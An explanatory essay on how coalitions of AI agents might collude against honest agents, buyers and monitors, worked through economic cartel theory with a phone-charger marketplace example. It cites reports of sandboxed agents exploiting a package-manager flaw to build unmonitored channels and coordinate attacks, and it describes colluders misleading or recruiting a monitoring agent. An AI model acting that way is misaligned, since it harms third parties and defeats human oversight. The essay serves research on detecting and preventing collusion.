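# How coordinated AI agents can exploit honest agents in mixed populations

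## What it means for some agents to collude against the rest

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as setting prices, placing orders, writing code or checking the work of other programs. As more companies use agents, those with different owners meet in the same markets and on shared systems. Some of them may then cooperate in ways nobody else wants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this AI collusion, and note that the word "collusion" usually implies secrecy and harm to someone outside the group. Often only a few of the agents take part. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) warns that a small colluding group can distort markets, audits or shared decisions while appearing to behave normally.

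Suppose ten selling agents list the same phone charger on an online marketplace, each for a different shop. Every shop pays £8 for a charger, and competition has brought the selling price down to £10. Three of the agents then begin to coordinate. They might all raise their price to £11, or sell at a loss until a fourth seller leaves the site. If the marketplace uses another AI agent to look for suspicious pricing, they might agree on a story to tell it, or persuade it to join them.

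The three form a coalition, a subset of agents that coordinate their actions for their joint benefit. The other seven are outsiders, agents in the same population that don't belong to the coalition. An outsider may have a scheme of its own, whereas an honest agent pursues its assigned task within the rules and has no side agreement. The agent that looks for suspicious pricing is a monitor, a person or program whose job is to observe others and report or stop misconduct. A mixed population contains both coalition members and honest agents, or agents built on different models.

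This definition of a coalition requires neither secrecy nor illegality. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) gives the more usual definition, a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules that benefits several actors at others' expense. That works well where the rules are settled, but for AI agents they often are not. Hammond and colleagues point out that existing law may not cover some forms of AI collusion, and that it is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm. They also include cases in which the agents had no competing interests to overcome, because they all share a goal that their owners would reject. It seems safer to ask what the agents do together and whom it harms, and to treat lawfulness as a separate matter.

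A coalition's gain usually comes out of the surplus, which is the total gain that an exchange or joint task creates for the parties to divide. Collusion on price shifts some of this surplus from one party to another and destroys some of it. If a buyer would pay up to £13 for the charger, which cost the seller £8, the sale creates £5 of surplus whatever the price. At £10 the buyer gets £3 of it and the seller £2. If every listing rises to £11, the buyer gets £2 and the seller £3. Another buyer, who would pay at most £10.50, used to buy at £10, and that sale created £2.50 of surplus. At £11 this buyer goes without, and nobody gets the £2.50.

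### Who pays

The best-known victims of collusion are those on the other side of the market. Buyers pay more when sellers collude, and the seller at an auction receives less when bidders do. Drivers in Germany paid for higher margins after many petrol stations began adopting simple pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues, whose study Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations.

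A coalition can also harm rivals on its own side of the market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, describes the European case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with the vessels of one targeted company. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites research in which agents built on language models learned exclusionary strategies by themselves. A coalition can harm rivals even when it does not gain from doing so. In one laboratory game in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), the average score of two victims fell from 5.54 to 0.32, while the two colluders' scores did not change significantly.

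The third possible victim is the monitor, which loses the ability to do its job, and this harms the people who rely on it. The problem extends beyond markets because several methods for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check another. Hammond and colleagues list adversarial training, in which one system searches for another's faults, and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise work they could not check alone. Both depend on the systems not cooperating with each other.

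Outside the laboratory, agents have already worked together to get around controls. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen et al., 2026) describes a recent security incident involving agents confined to sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them. The agents exploited a flaw in a package manager, a tool for installing software, to build unmonitored channels to one another, which they used to coordinate attacks on third parties. Anyone monitoring for such a group does not know in advance which agents belong to it, and ten agents can form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more.

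One coalition can harm one of these parties and benefit another. When the three charger sellers move to £11, buyers who stay with them lose £1 each, but the seven outsiders pick up the buyers who leave and may be able to raise their own prices a little. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017) conclude that in industries with many firms, each firm has an incentive to wait for others to form a cartel, stay out, and benefit from the high price. If the three instead sell at £7 until a rival gives up, the rivals are harmed and buyers benefit while the low price lasts. A monitor that looks only for high prices would miss this plan. So we have to ask who is harmed for each coalition and each plan, and sometimes for each stage of a plan, since the low price may end when the rival leaves.

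### What holds a coalition together and what pulls it apart

This example involves two members, A and B, and leaves out the outsiders for now. Ten buyers a day buy from whichever agent charges less, splitting evenly if the prices match. Each agent can charge £11, for a margin of £3 per sale, or £10, for a margin of £2. Their daily profits are as follows.

| | B charges £11 | B charges £10 |
|---|---|---|
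| **A charges £11** | A £15, B £15 | A £0, B £20 |
| **A charges £10** | A £20, B £0 | A £10, B £10 |

A earns more by charging £10, whatever B does. If B charges £11, A earns £20 instead of £15, and if B charges £10, A earns £10 instead of nothing. The same is true for B. Both charging £10 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both would earn more if they both charged £11, but that is not an equilibrium, because each member of the coalition has a constant incentive to break the agreement, worth £5 a day in this example.

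Repeated play can keep A and B from undercutting each other. Suppose they meet every day, and each follows the rule "charge £11 as long as the other does; after any cut, charge £10 for good". An agent that cuts its price now earns an extra £5 today but loses £5 on every later day. Whether the cut pays depends on how much weight the agent puts on the future, expressed as a discount factor δ, meaning that £1 tomorrow is worth £δ today. The later losses add up to 5(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 5δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the £5 gain whenever δ is at least 1/2. Neither agent then gains by cutting its price, so following the rule is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

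Ivaldi and colleagues work out a general version. Let n sellers with identical goods and costs share a total profit of π per period at the collusive price. One that undercuts by a hair takes the whole of π once, and a price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero. A seller that stays in line earns π/n in every period, which is worth π/(n(1 − δ)) in all. Staying is at least as good as cheating if

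δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten. Collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups because each member has a smaller share of the market to lose and more of it to gain by defecting.

These thresholds are less demanding than they look. If the discount factor reflects nothing but interest, three sellers can sustain the high price as long as the interest rate is below 50% per period, and for software that reprices every day or every minute a period is very short. Capobianco and Gonzaga make the same point about digital markets: where firms can see and punish a price cut almost at once, collusion can always be an equilibrium, however many firms there are. (An agent whose instructions reward only today's sales is an exception. Its discount factor is zero whatever the banks charge.)

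Collusion may not happen even where it can be an equilibrium. The punishment must cost a cheat enough to deter cheating, and the others must still find it in their interest to carry it out when the time comes. Competing at £10 every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which one a given industry will reach. The formula also assumes that every seller is part of the agreement. When only three agents in ten collude, the other seven have promised nothing, so they can undercut £11 whenever they like, and the threat that keeps A and B in line does not apply to them. New entrants also weaken the agreement, because they reduce the collusive profit whether or not anyone has cheated. Members then have less to lose from a price war, so the threat of one is less of a deterrent.

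The members could have arrived at their rule through explicit or tacit collusion. Collusion is explicit if they communicate or make an agreement. In a 2016 CMA case, for example, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to keep to the deal. Collusion is tacit if they coordinate on a jointly profitable outcome without communicating or agreeing. For example, A raises its price, B follows, and each learns that if it cuts its price, the other will too. The profits in the table are the same either way, but the legal position differs. The main British prohibition requires an agreement or a concerted practice between firms. For tacit cases, the CMA points to its market investigations, which can lead to remedies without proof of any understanding.

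The line between the two may be hard to draw with AI agents. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents may communicate in ways very unlike humans do, and that their decisions can also become correlated through a common cause. Two agents built on the same model might both settle on £11 because they reason alike, without exchanging messages or learning from each other's prices.

### Where the question comes from in AI research

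Economists have long studied cartels, but collusion has only recently become its own research programme in AI safety, largely because so many safety proposals have AI systems monitor one another. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list collusion as one of three basic ways groups of agents can fail. The others are miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to reach a deal that would have helped them all.

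In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) as part of its Alignment Project, then a fund of over £15 million. Under the heading of collusion and commitment, it asks how to prevent collusion between AI agents and the system that monitors them, and what "independent" has to mean when a safety scheme relies on independent models. It also raises the possibility, missing from the table above, that an AI agent may be able to make a promise another agent can check, by showing it its code or written reasoning. Human cartel members have rarely been able to do that, and a promise both sides can verify would remove much of the incentive to cheat.

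In its call for proposals *Collusion*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for general results on how factors such as the number of agents, their similarity and their means of communication make collusion easier or harder. It is unlikely to fund work that only shows a correlation between some condition and collusion in one particular setting. This standard is also useful for judging the experiments so far, many of which use a single game or simulated market.

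More money followed in June 2026, when Google DeepMind, the Foundation and other funders announced up to $10 million for research on large populations of agents (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Foundation lists resilience to "adversarial sub-populations" among its topics, a more general form of the problem of the three sellers among ten.

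### What existing theory predicts

Three older bodies of theory deal with groups in which only some members collude or cheat, and they predict different outcomes. Price-leadership theory, which studies a cartel that sells alongside independent firms, predicts that a small coalition mostly enriches the outsiders and stays weak. The theory of limit pricing predicts that a coalition can hold outsiders down by keeping its price below the most profitable level, which gives rivals little reason to enter and monitors little reason for suspicion. Evolutionary work on cheaters predicts that cheating is advantageous while it is rare and stops being so as it spreads, unless the cheaters can recognise each other and cooperate among themselves. For the seven honest sellers of phone chargers, the first theory predicts a windfall, the second a slow squeeze, and the third an outcome that depends on how many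 of the ten sellers are cheating.

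## The case that a small coalition enriches outsiders and stays weak

In price leadership, one seller or a group of sellers sets a price and the rest of the market follows. Kim, Hao and Dobson, in *Identifying Price Leadership Structures in Oligopoly*, trace the oldest version to Forchheimer (1908), who described one dominant firm surrounded by small competitors, and a later one to Saving (1970), who replaced the dominant firm with a colluding group. Saving's version has the same structure as the example of three charger sellers among ten. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked who gains from such a group and whether it would hold together.

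The charger example needs one change to fit their model. Every charger in it cost £8 however many a shop sold, so each outsider would want to sell without limit at £11, and the coalition would have no customers left. In their model, each extra unit costs a seller more than the one before, perhaps because staff work overtime or the cheapest stock runs out, so every outsider stops selling at some point.

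### The model

There are n identical sellers of the same good. Producing a quantity q costs a seller C(q), and the marginal cost C′(q), the cost of one more unit, rises with q. Buyers want a total quantity D(p) at price p, and D(p) falls as p rises. A cartel is formed by k of the sellers, and the other n − k are called the fringe.

The cartel announces a price. Each fringe seller takes that price as given and sells until its marginal cost has risen to the price, which gives a quantity S(p). The cartel is left with what economists call the residual demand:

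RD(k, p) = D(p) − (n − k)S(p).

Members choose the price that maximises their joint profit on this residual demand, and they split production equally. A higher price reduces their sales because buyers buy less and the fringe sells more.

Fringe sellers always earn more per head than members. Call the cartel's price p\*, a member's output q_d and profit π_d, and a fringe seller's output q_c and profit π_c. A fringe seller could copy a member and produce q_d, in which case it would earn exactly π_d. It can do better. The cartel holds its members' output down, since an extra unit from any of them would lower the price of everything the cartel sells, so at q_d the marginal cost is still below p\*. A fringe seller ignores that effect and goes on selling at a profit until it reaches q_c. In symbols,

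π_c = p\*q_c − C(q_c) > p\*q_d − C(q_d) = π_d.

George Stigler had noticed the problem in 1950, in a remark about mergers that d'Aspremont and colleagues quote. A firm that stays out of the merger gets the same price as the merged firms and sells more, so a merger's promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Members still do better than they would under competition, because the cartel could charge the competitive price but chooses a more profitable one. Each member also earns more as the cartel grows. Suppose one fringe seller joins and nobody changes price or output. The old members still earn π_d, and the newcomer still earns the higher π_c. The enlarged cartel can then cut its costs by spreading production evenly, and can raise its profit further by choosing a new price, so the average member earns more than π_d. Every seller therefore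 wants a cartel to exist, and members want others to join, but each seller would prefer to stay outside.

### Which cartels hold together

A partial cartel may last even though its members can see outsiders earning more. When a member leaves, the smaller cartel sets a lower price, and the leaver receives that lower price too. A member should therefore compare its current profit with an outsider's profit in a market where the cartel has one member fewer. d'Aspremont and colleagues define two conditions based on this comparison.

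- A cartel of k members is internally stable if no member gains by leaving: π_c(k − 1) ≤ π_d(k).
- It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining: π_d(k + 1) ≤ π_c(k).

A cartel that meets both conditions is stable, and with a finite number of sellers there is always at least one. The proof is a procedure for finding it. Start with a cartel of one, which is internally stable because a single price-setting seller does at least as well as under competition. If no outsider wants to join, the search is over. If one does, then π_d(2) > π_c(1), and the same inequality means that no member of a cartel of two wants to leave. Now ask whether a third seller would join, and so on. Either the procedure stops at a size where nobody wants to join, or it reaches n, where nobody is left outside. (A "cartel" of one is only a seller whose price the others follow, so the theorem alone does not guarantee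 any collusion.)

The argument fails for a continuum of sellers, an idealisation of very large markets in which each seller's share is infinitely small. A seller that leaves a cartel then has no effect on the price and always earns more as an outsider, so no cartel of any size is internally stable. The search for a stable cartel also has no smallest cartel to start from. Whether a coalition lasts therefore depends on how much one member's departure moves the price.

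### Ten sellers

d'Aspremont and colleagues illustrate the model with demand D(p) = n(1 − p) and cost C(q) = q²/2. Marginal cost is then simply q, so a fringe seller sells S(p) = p. Let a = k/n be the cartel's share of the sellers. Dividing the residual demand among the members leaves each with

q = [1 − (2 − a)p]/a.

A member's profit, pq − q²/2, is highest when q = (2 − a)p/2. Putting the two expressions for q together gives the cartel's price, and the profits follow from it:

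- price: p\* = 2/(4 − a²)
- profit per member: π_d = 1/(2(4 − a²))
- profit per fringe seller: π_c = 2/(4 − a²)²

With no cartel, a is zero, the price is 0.500 and everyone earns 0.1250. For ten sellers the formulas give these figures.

| Members | Price | Profit per member | Profit per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.1250 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.1263 | 0.1275 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.1279 | 0.1308 |
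| 4 | 0.521 | 0.1302 | 0.1356 |
| 9 | 0.627 | 0.1567 | 0.1965 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.1667 | – |

A cartel of three is stable. A member that left would see its profit fall from 0.1279 to 0.1275, the outsider's profit when two remain, and an outsider that joined would see its profit fall from 0.1308 to 0.1302. A cartel of two is not stable, because an outsider earning 0.1275 could join and earn 0.1279. Larger cartels are not stable either, because members can earn more by leaving until only three remain. If all ten sellers joined, each would earn 0.1667, a third more than under competition, but any one of them could leave and earn 0.1965.

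Each of the three members sells 15% less than an outsider does, and the price rises by 2.3%. A member's profit rises by only about 2.3%, while an outsider's rises by about 4.7%. Buyers' total surplus falls by 0.0569. The three members together receive about 15% of that amount and the seven outsiders about 72%. The remaining 13% is lost, partly because some sales no longer happen and partly because production has moved from members to outsiders, whose last units cost more to make.

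Members also have little incentive to stay in the cartel. A member that left would lose about 0.3% of its profit, so even a small cost of membership, such as communication costs or the risk of a fine, would be enough to make it leave.

In *On the Stability of Collusion* (1986), d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz prove that three is the only stable size in this example however many sellers there are, provided there are at least three. With the formulas above, the condition that no member leaves becomes

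4n²(k² − 4k + 2) ≤ (k − 1)⁴,

and the condition that no outsider joins becomes

4n²(k² − 2k − 1) ≥ k⁴.

At k = 3, the left side of the first condition is −4n², so the condition always holds. The second condition requires 8n² ≥ 81, which is true for four or more sellers. At k = 4, the first condition would require 8n² ≤ 81, which is false for any market with at least four sellers. A three-member cartel matters less as the market grows. Among a hundred sellers, forming the cartel would raise a member's profit by about 0.02%.

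The number three is specific to this example. In the discussion printed with the 1986 paper, d'Aspremont told the economist Reinhard Selten that there was no reason to expect it in other markets, or to expect the coalition's size to stay the same as the market grows. Avner Shaked traced the number to the assumption that demand is linear in price and grows in proportion to the number of consumers. The 1983 paper leaves open whether the share of sellers in a stable coalition shrinks towards zero in general. The coalition's weakness has therefore been shown only in one example, though with a plausible reason behind it, while the outsiders' advantage is proved for every market of this kind.

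### When the coalition holds back output

In the price-leadership model, even a small cartel gains a little. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, found that such a cartel can lose under Cournot competition, where all sellers choose their quantities at the same time and the price adjusts until everything is sold. The paper is about mergers, but the same arithmetic applies to a coalition whose members choose their output jointly.

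With linear demand and a constant cost per unit, each of m independent sellers earns 1/(m + 1)² in suitable units, so ten sellers earn 1/121 each. If three of them form a coalition that acts as one seller, the market has eight sellers, and each earns 1/81. The coalition has to split its 1/81 among three members, so each member gets 1/243, about half of what it earned before, while each outsider earns about 50% more. The coalition cuts its output to raise the price, and the outsiders respond by producing more, which brings the price part of the way back down.

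Currarini and Marini (2014), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, set out the general condition. A coalition of s sellers out of n gains only if

s ≥ (2n + 3 − √(4n + 5))/2,

which always comes to at least 80% of the sellers. For ten sellers the right-hand side is 8.15, so it takes nine. Eight members would earn 1/128 each, slightly less than the 1/121 they started with, and nine would earn 1/81.

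A coalition of three gains as a price leader but loses when it chooses its quantity at the same time as everyone else, because only the price leader has a safe fallback. The leader moves first and can choose the competitive price, so leading cannot make it worse off. A coalition that chooses its quantity simultaneously might prefer to keep producing as much as before, but the outsiders know that once it has formed it will want to cut back, and they plan their own output accordingly.

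Later work has narrowed the result. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a well-behaved, nonlinear demand function with which any group of merging sellers gains. A survey by Huck, Konrad and Müller, *Merger without Cost Advantages*, lists other features that matter, including who moves first, what each firm knows and how the merged firm organises itself. For example, a coalition that can commit to a large output before the others choose theirs may gain at their expense. The nine-in-ten requirement applies to a coalition that restrains its output and cannot commit, so it is not a general law about coalitions.

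### When the coalition raises prices on goods that differ

Most sellers on a marketplace choose prices rather than quantities, and their goods are rarely identical. For example, one charger may have a longer cable, while another comes from a shop with better reviews. In *Incentives to form coalitions with Bertrand competition*, Deneckere and Davidson (1985) studied sellers of such goods under Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices simultaneously. They found that a coalition of any size gains, and that larger coalitions gain more.

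The difference comes from how outsiders respond. Under quantity competition, outsiders produce more when a coalition cuts its output, which hurts the coalition. Under price competition with differentiated goods, a coalition that raises its prices makes it profitable for outsiders to raise theirs a little too, which helps the coalition.

Suppose ten sellers have no costs, and a seller that charges p sells 1 − p − 10(p − p̄), where p̄ is the average of all ten prices. Acting separately, they all charge 0.091. If three of them set their prices jointly, those three charge 0.103 and the other seven raise their prices to 0.094. Members then earn about 3.6% more than before, and outsiders about 6.0% more. Here a coalition of any size raises its members' earnings, but outsiders gain more because they benefit more from their rivals' price increases and lose fewer customers.

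*Leadership Cartels in Industries with Differentiated Products* (Posada, 2001) combines differentiated goods with a cartel that sets its price first. Outsiders again earn more than members at every cartel size. In Posada's calculations, which stop short of a full proof, a cartel of three is again stable when there are six or more sellers, however similar the goods are. The only other stable cartel in those markets is one of the whole industry, which holds together only when the goods are nearly identical.

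The three charger sellers can therefore expect a small gain if they compete on price and a loss if they compete on quantity and cannot commit. In all these cases the seven outsiders gain more than they do. An experimenter who puts a coalition of AI agents into such a market should see the outsiders' profits rise with the price. If those profits fall, the coalition must be doing something other than holding up the price.

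### Following a leader for its information

Sellers may follow a price leader even when there is no cartel. In 1951 the economist Jesse Markham described barometric leadership, in which rivals copy one firm's price changes because that firm is good at judging changes in cost and demand. The leader cannot impose a price, and the others would stop following if its changes no longer suited market conditions. Prices can therefore move together even in a fully competitive market.

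The same pattern can support collusion. In *Collusive Price Leadership* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1990), one firm knows more about the market than its rival. That firm announces a price and the other matches it. If the gap in knowledge is large enough, the less informed firm prefers to follow, so the two need not negotiate over who leads. The leader earns more than the follower because the follower is part of the arrangement and does not use the leader's price to take its sales. This reverses the result for a cartel and its fringe, where the outsiders earn more. Rotemberg and Saloner also found that society can be worse off than under open collusion.

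A tacit arrangement of this sort may be weak for reasons unrelated to outsiders. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) assumes that firms share only the understanding that rivals will at least match any price increase. The firms have not agreed on who should raise prices first or how high prices should go, and the price they eventually reach is lower than the best price they could have sustained by colluding.

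A monitor therefore learns little from seeing several agents copy one agent's price. They may be following that agent because it is better informed, colluding with it, or selling as much as they can at a price that a cartel has set. Researchers have begun to test price leadership with agents built on language models, which may also match prices only because they reason alike.

### Threats and promises

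The stability conditions rest on the assumption that when a member leaves, the remaining members adjust their price to suit their smaller number and do nothing to punish the leaver. Joseph Stiglitz objected to this in the discussion of the 1986 paper. He pointed out that in a repeated game, members can make the threat of punishment credible by also punishing any member that fails to carry it out.

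In Posada's model, how large a cartel can last depends on what the other members do after one undercuts them. Suppose the member that undercuts gains for one period, after which the others either carry on colluding without it or give up colluding for good. If they carry on, no cartel larger than three survives while any seller remains outside it, however patient the members are. If they give up, much larger cartels can survive. For ten sellers whose goods are halfway between unrelated and identical, Posada's formula implies that a cartel of three holds as long as the interest rate is below about 95% per period, and a cartel of nine as long as it is below about 46%. Agents that change prices every day are unlikely to face a daily interest rate above either limit.

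In the quantity model, a coalition's stability also depends on what the remaining members do when one leaves. In the coalition of nine, each member earns 1/81. A member that left would earn 1/16 if the other eight stayed together, but only 1/121 if its departure broke up the whole coalition. Currarini and Marini show that coalitions above the 80% threshold are stable if any departure breaks up the whole coalition.

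Posada doubts that such a threat is collectively credible. Giving up the cartel punishes the loyal members along with the deserter, and once the deserter has gone, the others would usually do better to keep what remains. Gabszewicz gave Stiglitz a related answer, from a model in which each firm can produce only a limited amount. A few deserters cannot sell enough to push the cartel's price down far, so under some conditions the cartel loses less by tolerating them than by responding. Michael Spence, also in the discussion, suggested treating stability against single departures as necessary but not sufficient for a lasting cartel.

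More recent theory gives some support to Stiglitz's side. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, finds that when firms compete repeatedly and differ in how much they value the future, price leadership makes collusion easier to sustain. The same could well be true of a market where agents have different owners and some are judged on this week's sales, others on this year's.

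Threats of this kind still don't affect outsiders, which have no agreement to break. To discipline outsiders, the coalition would have to harm them whether or not they had ever joined, for example by selling below cost, and take losses itself. But if AI agents could verifiably commit to dissolving the coalition as soon as any member leaves, there would be much less reason to expect only small coalitions.

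### What the model leaves out

d'Aspremont and colleagues acknowledge that their sellers have only two ways to behave. A seller either joins the cartel and maximises joint profit, or stays out and takes the price as given. It cannot join and cheat a little, or stay out and undercut. Taking the price as given is a reasonable description of a seller with a thousandth of the market. It is less convincing for one of seven outsiders among ten, each of which supplies about a tenth of all sales and could hardly fail to notice its own effect on the price. d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz themselves say that the assumption fits large markets best, and in their example those are the markets where the cartel achieves almost nothing.

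Members can also leave only one at a time. Shaked remarked that several might do better by leaving together, and a cartel that is safe against single departures may not be safe against joint ones.

The model assumes a fixed number of identical sellers. If outsiders earn more when a cartel forms, new sellers have a reason to enter. Worcester argued in 1957 that entry would wear down the market share of a single dominant firm. A coalition of AI agents may be especially exposed to entry, since starting another selling agent can cost very little. The model also does not let members use limit pricing, which means setting a price low enough to keep new rivals out.

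## The case that a coalition can hold outsiders down and avoid suspicion

Outsiders do well in the price-leadership model because the coalition sells less and leaves customers for them. If the coalition can instead commit to selling a lot before outsiders decide how much to sell, it takes customers from them. It may also keep its price low enough that newcomers stay away and investigators have no reason to look closely.

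### Committing to a large output

*Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe* (Shaffer, 1995) studies a coalition of k out of n sellers that sets its total output first. Each outsider sees that output and then chooses the quantity that maximises its own profit. Unlike the price-taking fringe, these outsiders take into account that selling more lowers the price.

Let the price be p = a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let every unit cost c to make. An outsider then sells (p − c)/b. The coalition can work this out in advance, and its best total output is (a − c)/2b, exactly what a monopolist would sell, however many outsiders there are. The profits are:

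- per member: (a − c)²/[4bk(n − k + 1)]
- per outsider: (a − c)²/[4b(n − k + 1)²]

Members therefore earn more than outsiders whenever k is below (n + 1)/2, which for ten sellers means a coalition of up to five.

Suppose that in the charger market, where a charger costs sellers £8, nobody would pay more than £30 and each £1 off the price sells ten more chargers a day. Ten sellers choosing their quantities independently would each sell 20 a day at £10 and earn £40. Shaffer's formulas give these results when some sellers commit to their quantities first.

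| Sellers who commit together | Price | Daily profit per member | Daily profit per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10.00 | – | £40.00 |
| 1 | £9.10 | £121.00 | £12.10 |
| 3 | £9.38 | £50.42 | £18.91 |
| 5 | £9.83 | £40.33 | £33.61 |
| 6 | £10.20 | £40.33 | £48.40 |
| 10 | £19.00 | £121.00 | – |

In a coalition of three sellers, each member's profit rises by 26%, each outsider's profit falls by 53%, and buyers pay about 60p less. If the same three chose their joint output at the same time as the other sellers, as in the merger model of Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, they would lose half their profit.

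Most of the advantage comes from moving first. A seller that could commit alone would triple its profit, and each of the first four partners it added would reduce its share. Coordination still matters if three sellers can all commit, because acting separately they would flood the market and earn £37.81 each, less than if nobody had committed.

The coalition's commitment to its output has to be binding. Once the seven outsiders have settled on selling about 96 chargers between them, the three members could more than double their joint profit by cutting their own output from 110 to about 62. Outsiders who expected that cut would produce more from the start, and the squeeze would fail. A human cartel might bind itself by buying stock or building a factory. Shaffer also assumes that some mechanism stops members from cheating on each other.

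Membership rules also matter, because a coalition can keep hurting outsiders only if it can refuse new members. Shaffer applies the same two stability conditions as d'Aspremont and colleagues and finds that any market of more than four sellers has exactly one stable coalition size, just over half the sellers. With ten sellers, the stable size is six, and the outsiders then earn more than the members and more than they did before the coalition formed. An outsider earning £18.91 beside a coalition of three would earn £43.21 by joining it, so outsiders keep joining until the coalition no longer hurts those still outside. The three original members would want to refuse the fourth, because its arrival would cut their earnings from £50.42 to £43.21 each.

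### A low price as a signal

A coalition may also want to keep new sellers out of the market. The economist Joe Bain argued in 1949 that established firms might hold their price down for this purpose. But a price is easy to change. A newcomer should care about how fierce competition will be after it arrives, and today's price may have no bearing on that. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, agree when the newcomer knows everything relevant. But if the established firm knows something the newcomer doesn't, such as its own costs, its price can reveal it.

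In an example, one established seller, which could be a coalition acting as one, sells chargers over two periods that count equally. Nobody will pay more than £14 for a charger, and each £1 off the price sells ten more. The established seller's cost per charger is either £8 or £6, and only that seller knows which. A newcomer with a cost of £8 per charger sees the first-period price and decides whether to spend £30 to enter. If it enters, the two sellers choose quantities in the second period, each knowing the other's cost.

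| | Established seller's cost is £8 | Established seller's cost is £6 |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price without entry | £11 | £10 |
| Profit per period without entry | £90 | £160 |
| Profit in the second period after entry | £40 | £111 |
| Newcomer's profit before set-up cost | £40 | £18 |

The newcomer would gain £10 by entering against a high-cost seller and lose £12 against a low-cost one. A low-cost seller therefore wants to prove that its cost is low. Charging £10 doesn't prove it, because a high-cost seller could copy that price, giving up £10 of profit now to save £50 later.

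Write M for a seller's profit per period without entry, D for its profit after entry, π(p) for its first-period profit at price p, and δ for the weight on the second period, which is 1 here. The subscripts H and L mark the high-cost and low-cost seller. A price p separates the two if

M_H − π_H(p) ≥ δ(M_H − D_H) and M_L − π_L(p) ≤ δ(M_L − D_L).

The left side of each inequality is what the seller gives up now by charging the low price, and the right side is what it gains later by keeping the newcomer out. The first condition ensures that a high-cost seller gains nothing by bluffing, and the second ensures that the signal is worthwhile for a low-cost seller. In the example, the first condition holds at any price up to £8.76. At £8.76 a low-cost seller gives up £15 to protect £49, so it charges that price and the newcomer stays away. A high-cost seller charges £11, and the newcomer enters.

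This low price does not keep out any newcomer that would have entered with full information. The newcomer still enters against the high-cost seller and avoids the low-cost one, and buyers pay £8.76 instead of £10. Exclusion happens in another equilibrium of the same game, in which both kinds of seller charge £10 and the newcomer learns nothing from the price. If it thinks a low cost is more than 45% likely, it stays out, even when the seller's cost is high and entry would have been profitable. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that entry can be less likely, equally likely or more likely than under full information. So an established seller's low price does not by itself show that it has kept anyone out.

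*A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing* (Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting, 2014) later applied the idea to the airline industry. It models a monopolist that signals its costs repeatedly, and presents evidence from airlines that such a model can explain how established firms price.

### Several sellers signalling at once

Established sellers may have to hide both their costs and whether a newcomer would meet a price war or a comfortable arrangement that it could share in. Harrington (1984), in *Noncooperative Behavior by a Cartel as an Entry-Deterring Signal*, found that entry is more likely when a newcomer sees higher profits beforehand, so the threat of entry pushes established firms to behave more competitively than they otherwise would. This is close to the plan described at the start, in which a coalition accepts a lower price now to keep the market to itself.

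In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a low cost belongs to the established firm alone and makes it a dangerous rival. But if the cost is common to the whole industry, a low cost makes entry attractive because a newcomer would share it. Harrington (1987), in *Oligopolistic Entry Deterrence under Incomplete Information*, shows that established firms can then deter entry with a high price, because it suggests that chargers are expensive for everybody to supply. They do this without colluding, and more potential entrants lead to a higher price and less entry.

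Bagwell and Ramey (1991), in *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, are more sceptical. They also assume that the established firms share a cost that only those firms know, but in their model the newcomer sees each firm's price separately. If two firms both distort their prices to influence the newcomer, either one could return to its most profitable price and the newcomer would still learn the true cost from the other. Neither firm then has a reason to keep giving up profit, so both stop distorting. The argument assumes that the newcomer interprets an unexpected pair of prices as one firm departing from its usual behaviour, and infers the cost from the other firm's price. Under that assumption, the only equilibrium in which prices reveal the cost is one where no firm distorts them. Harrington's opposite result may depend on the newcomer seeing only a single market price.

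Coalition members who can agree on their prices avoid the problem by distorting them together. But the three charger sellers share their market with seven others who know what a charger costs. If newcomers can see those seven prices, then by the same reasoning the three sellers probably cannot deceive them for long. Joint deception seems most feasible when the coalition includes every seller whose price a newcomer can see.

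### Raising prices under suspicion

An investigator differs from other audiences because it can penalize members for what they have already done. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, studies how a cartel sets prices when it fears discovery. His starting point was that cartels in standard models jumped straight to their chosen price, while the cartels that authorities had caught in lysine, graphite electrodes and vitamins had reached theirs gradually.

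In the model, identical firms set prices in every period and can see one another's past prices. Four factors affect the cartel's price.

- In each period there is some probability of detection, φ(P_t, P_{t−1}), which depends on today's price and yesterday's. It is lowest when the price stays put and rises with larger changes. Part of it may have nothing to do with prices, for instance the risk that an employee talks.
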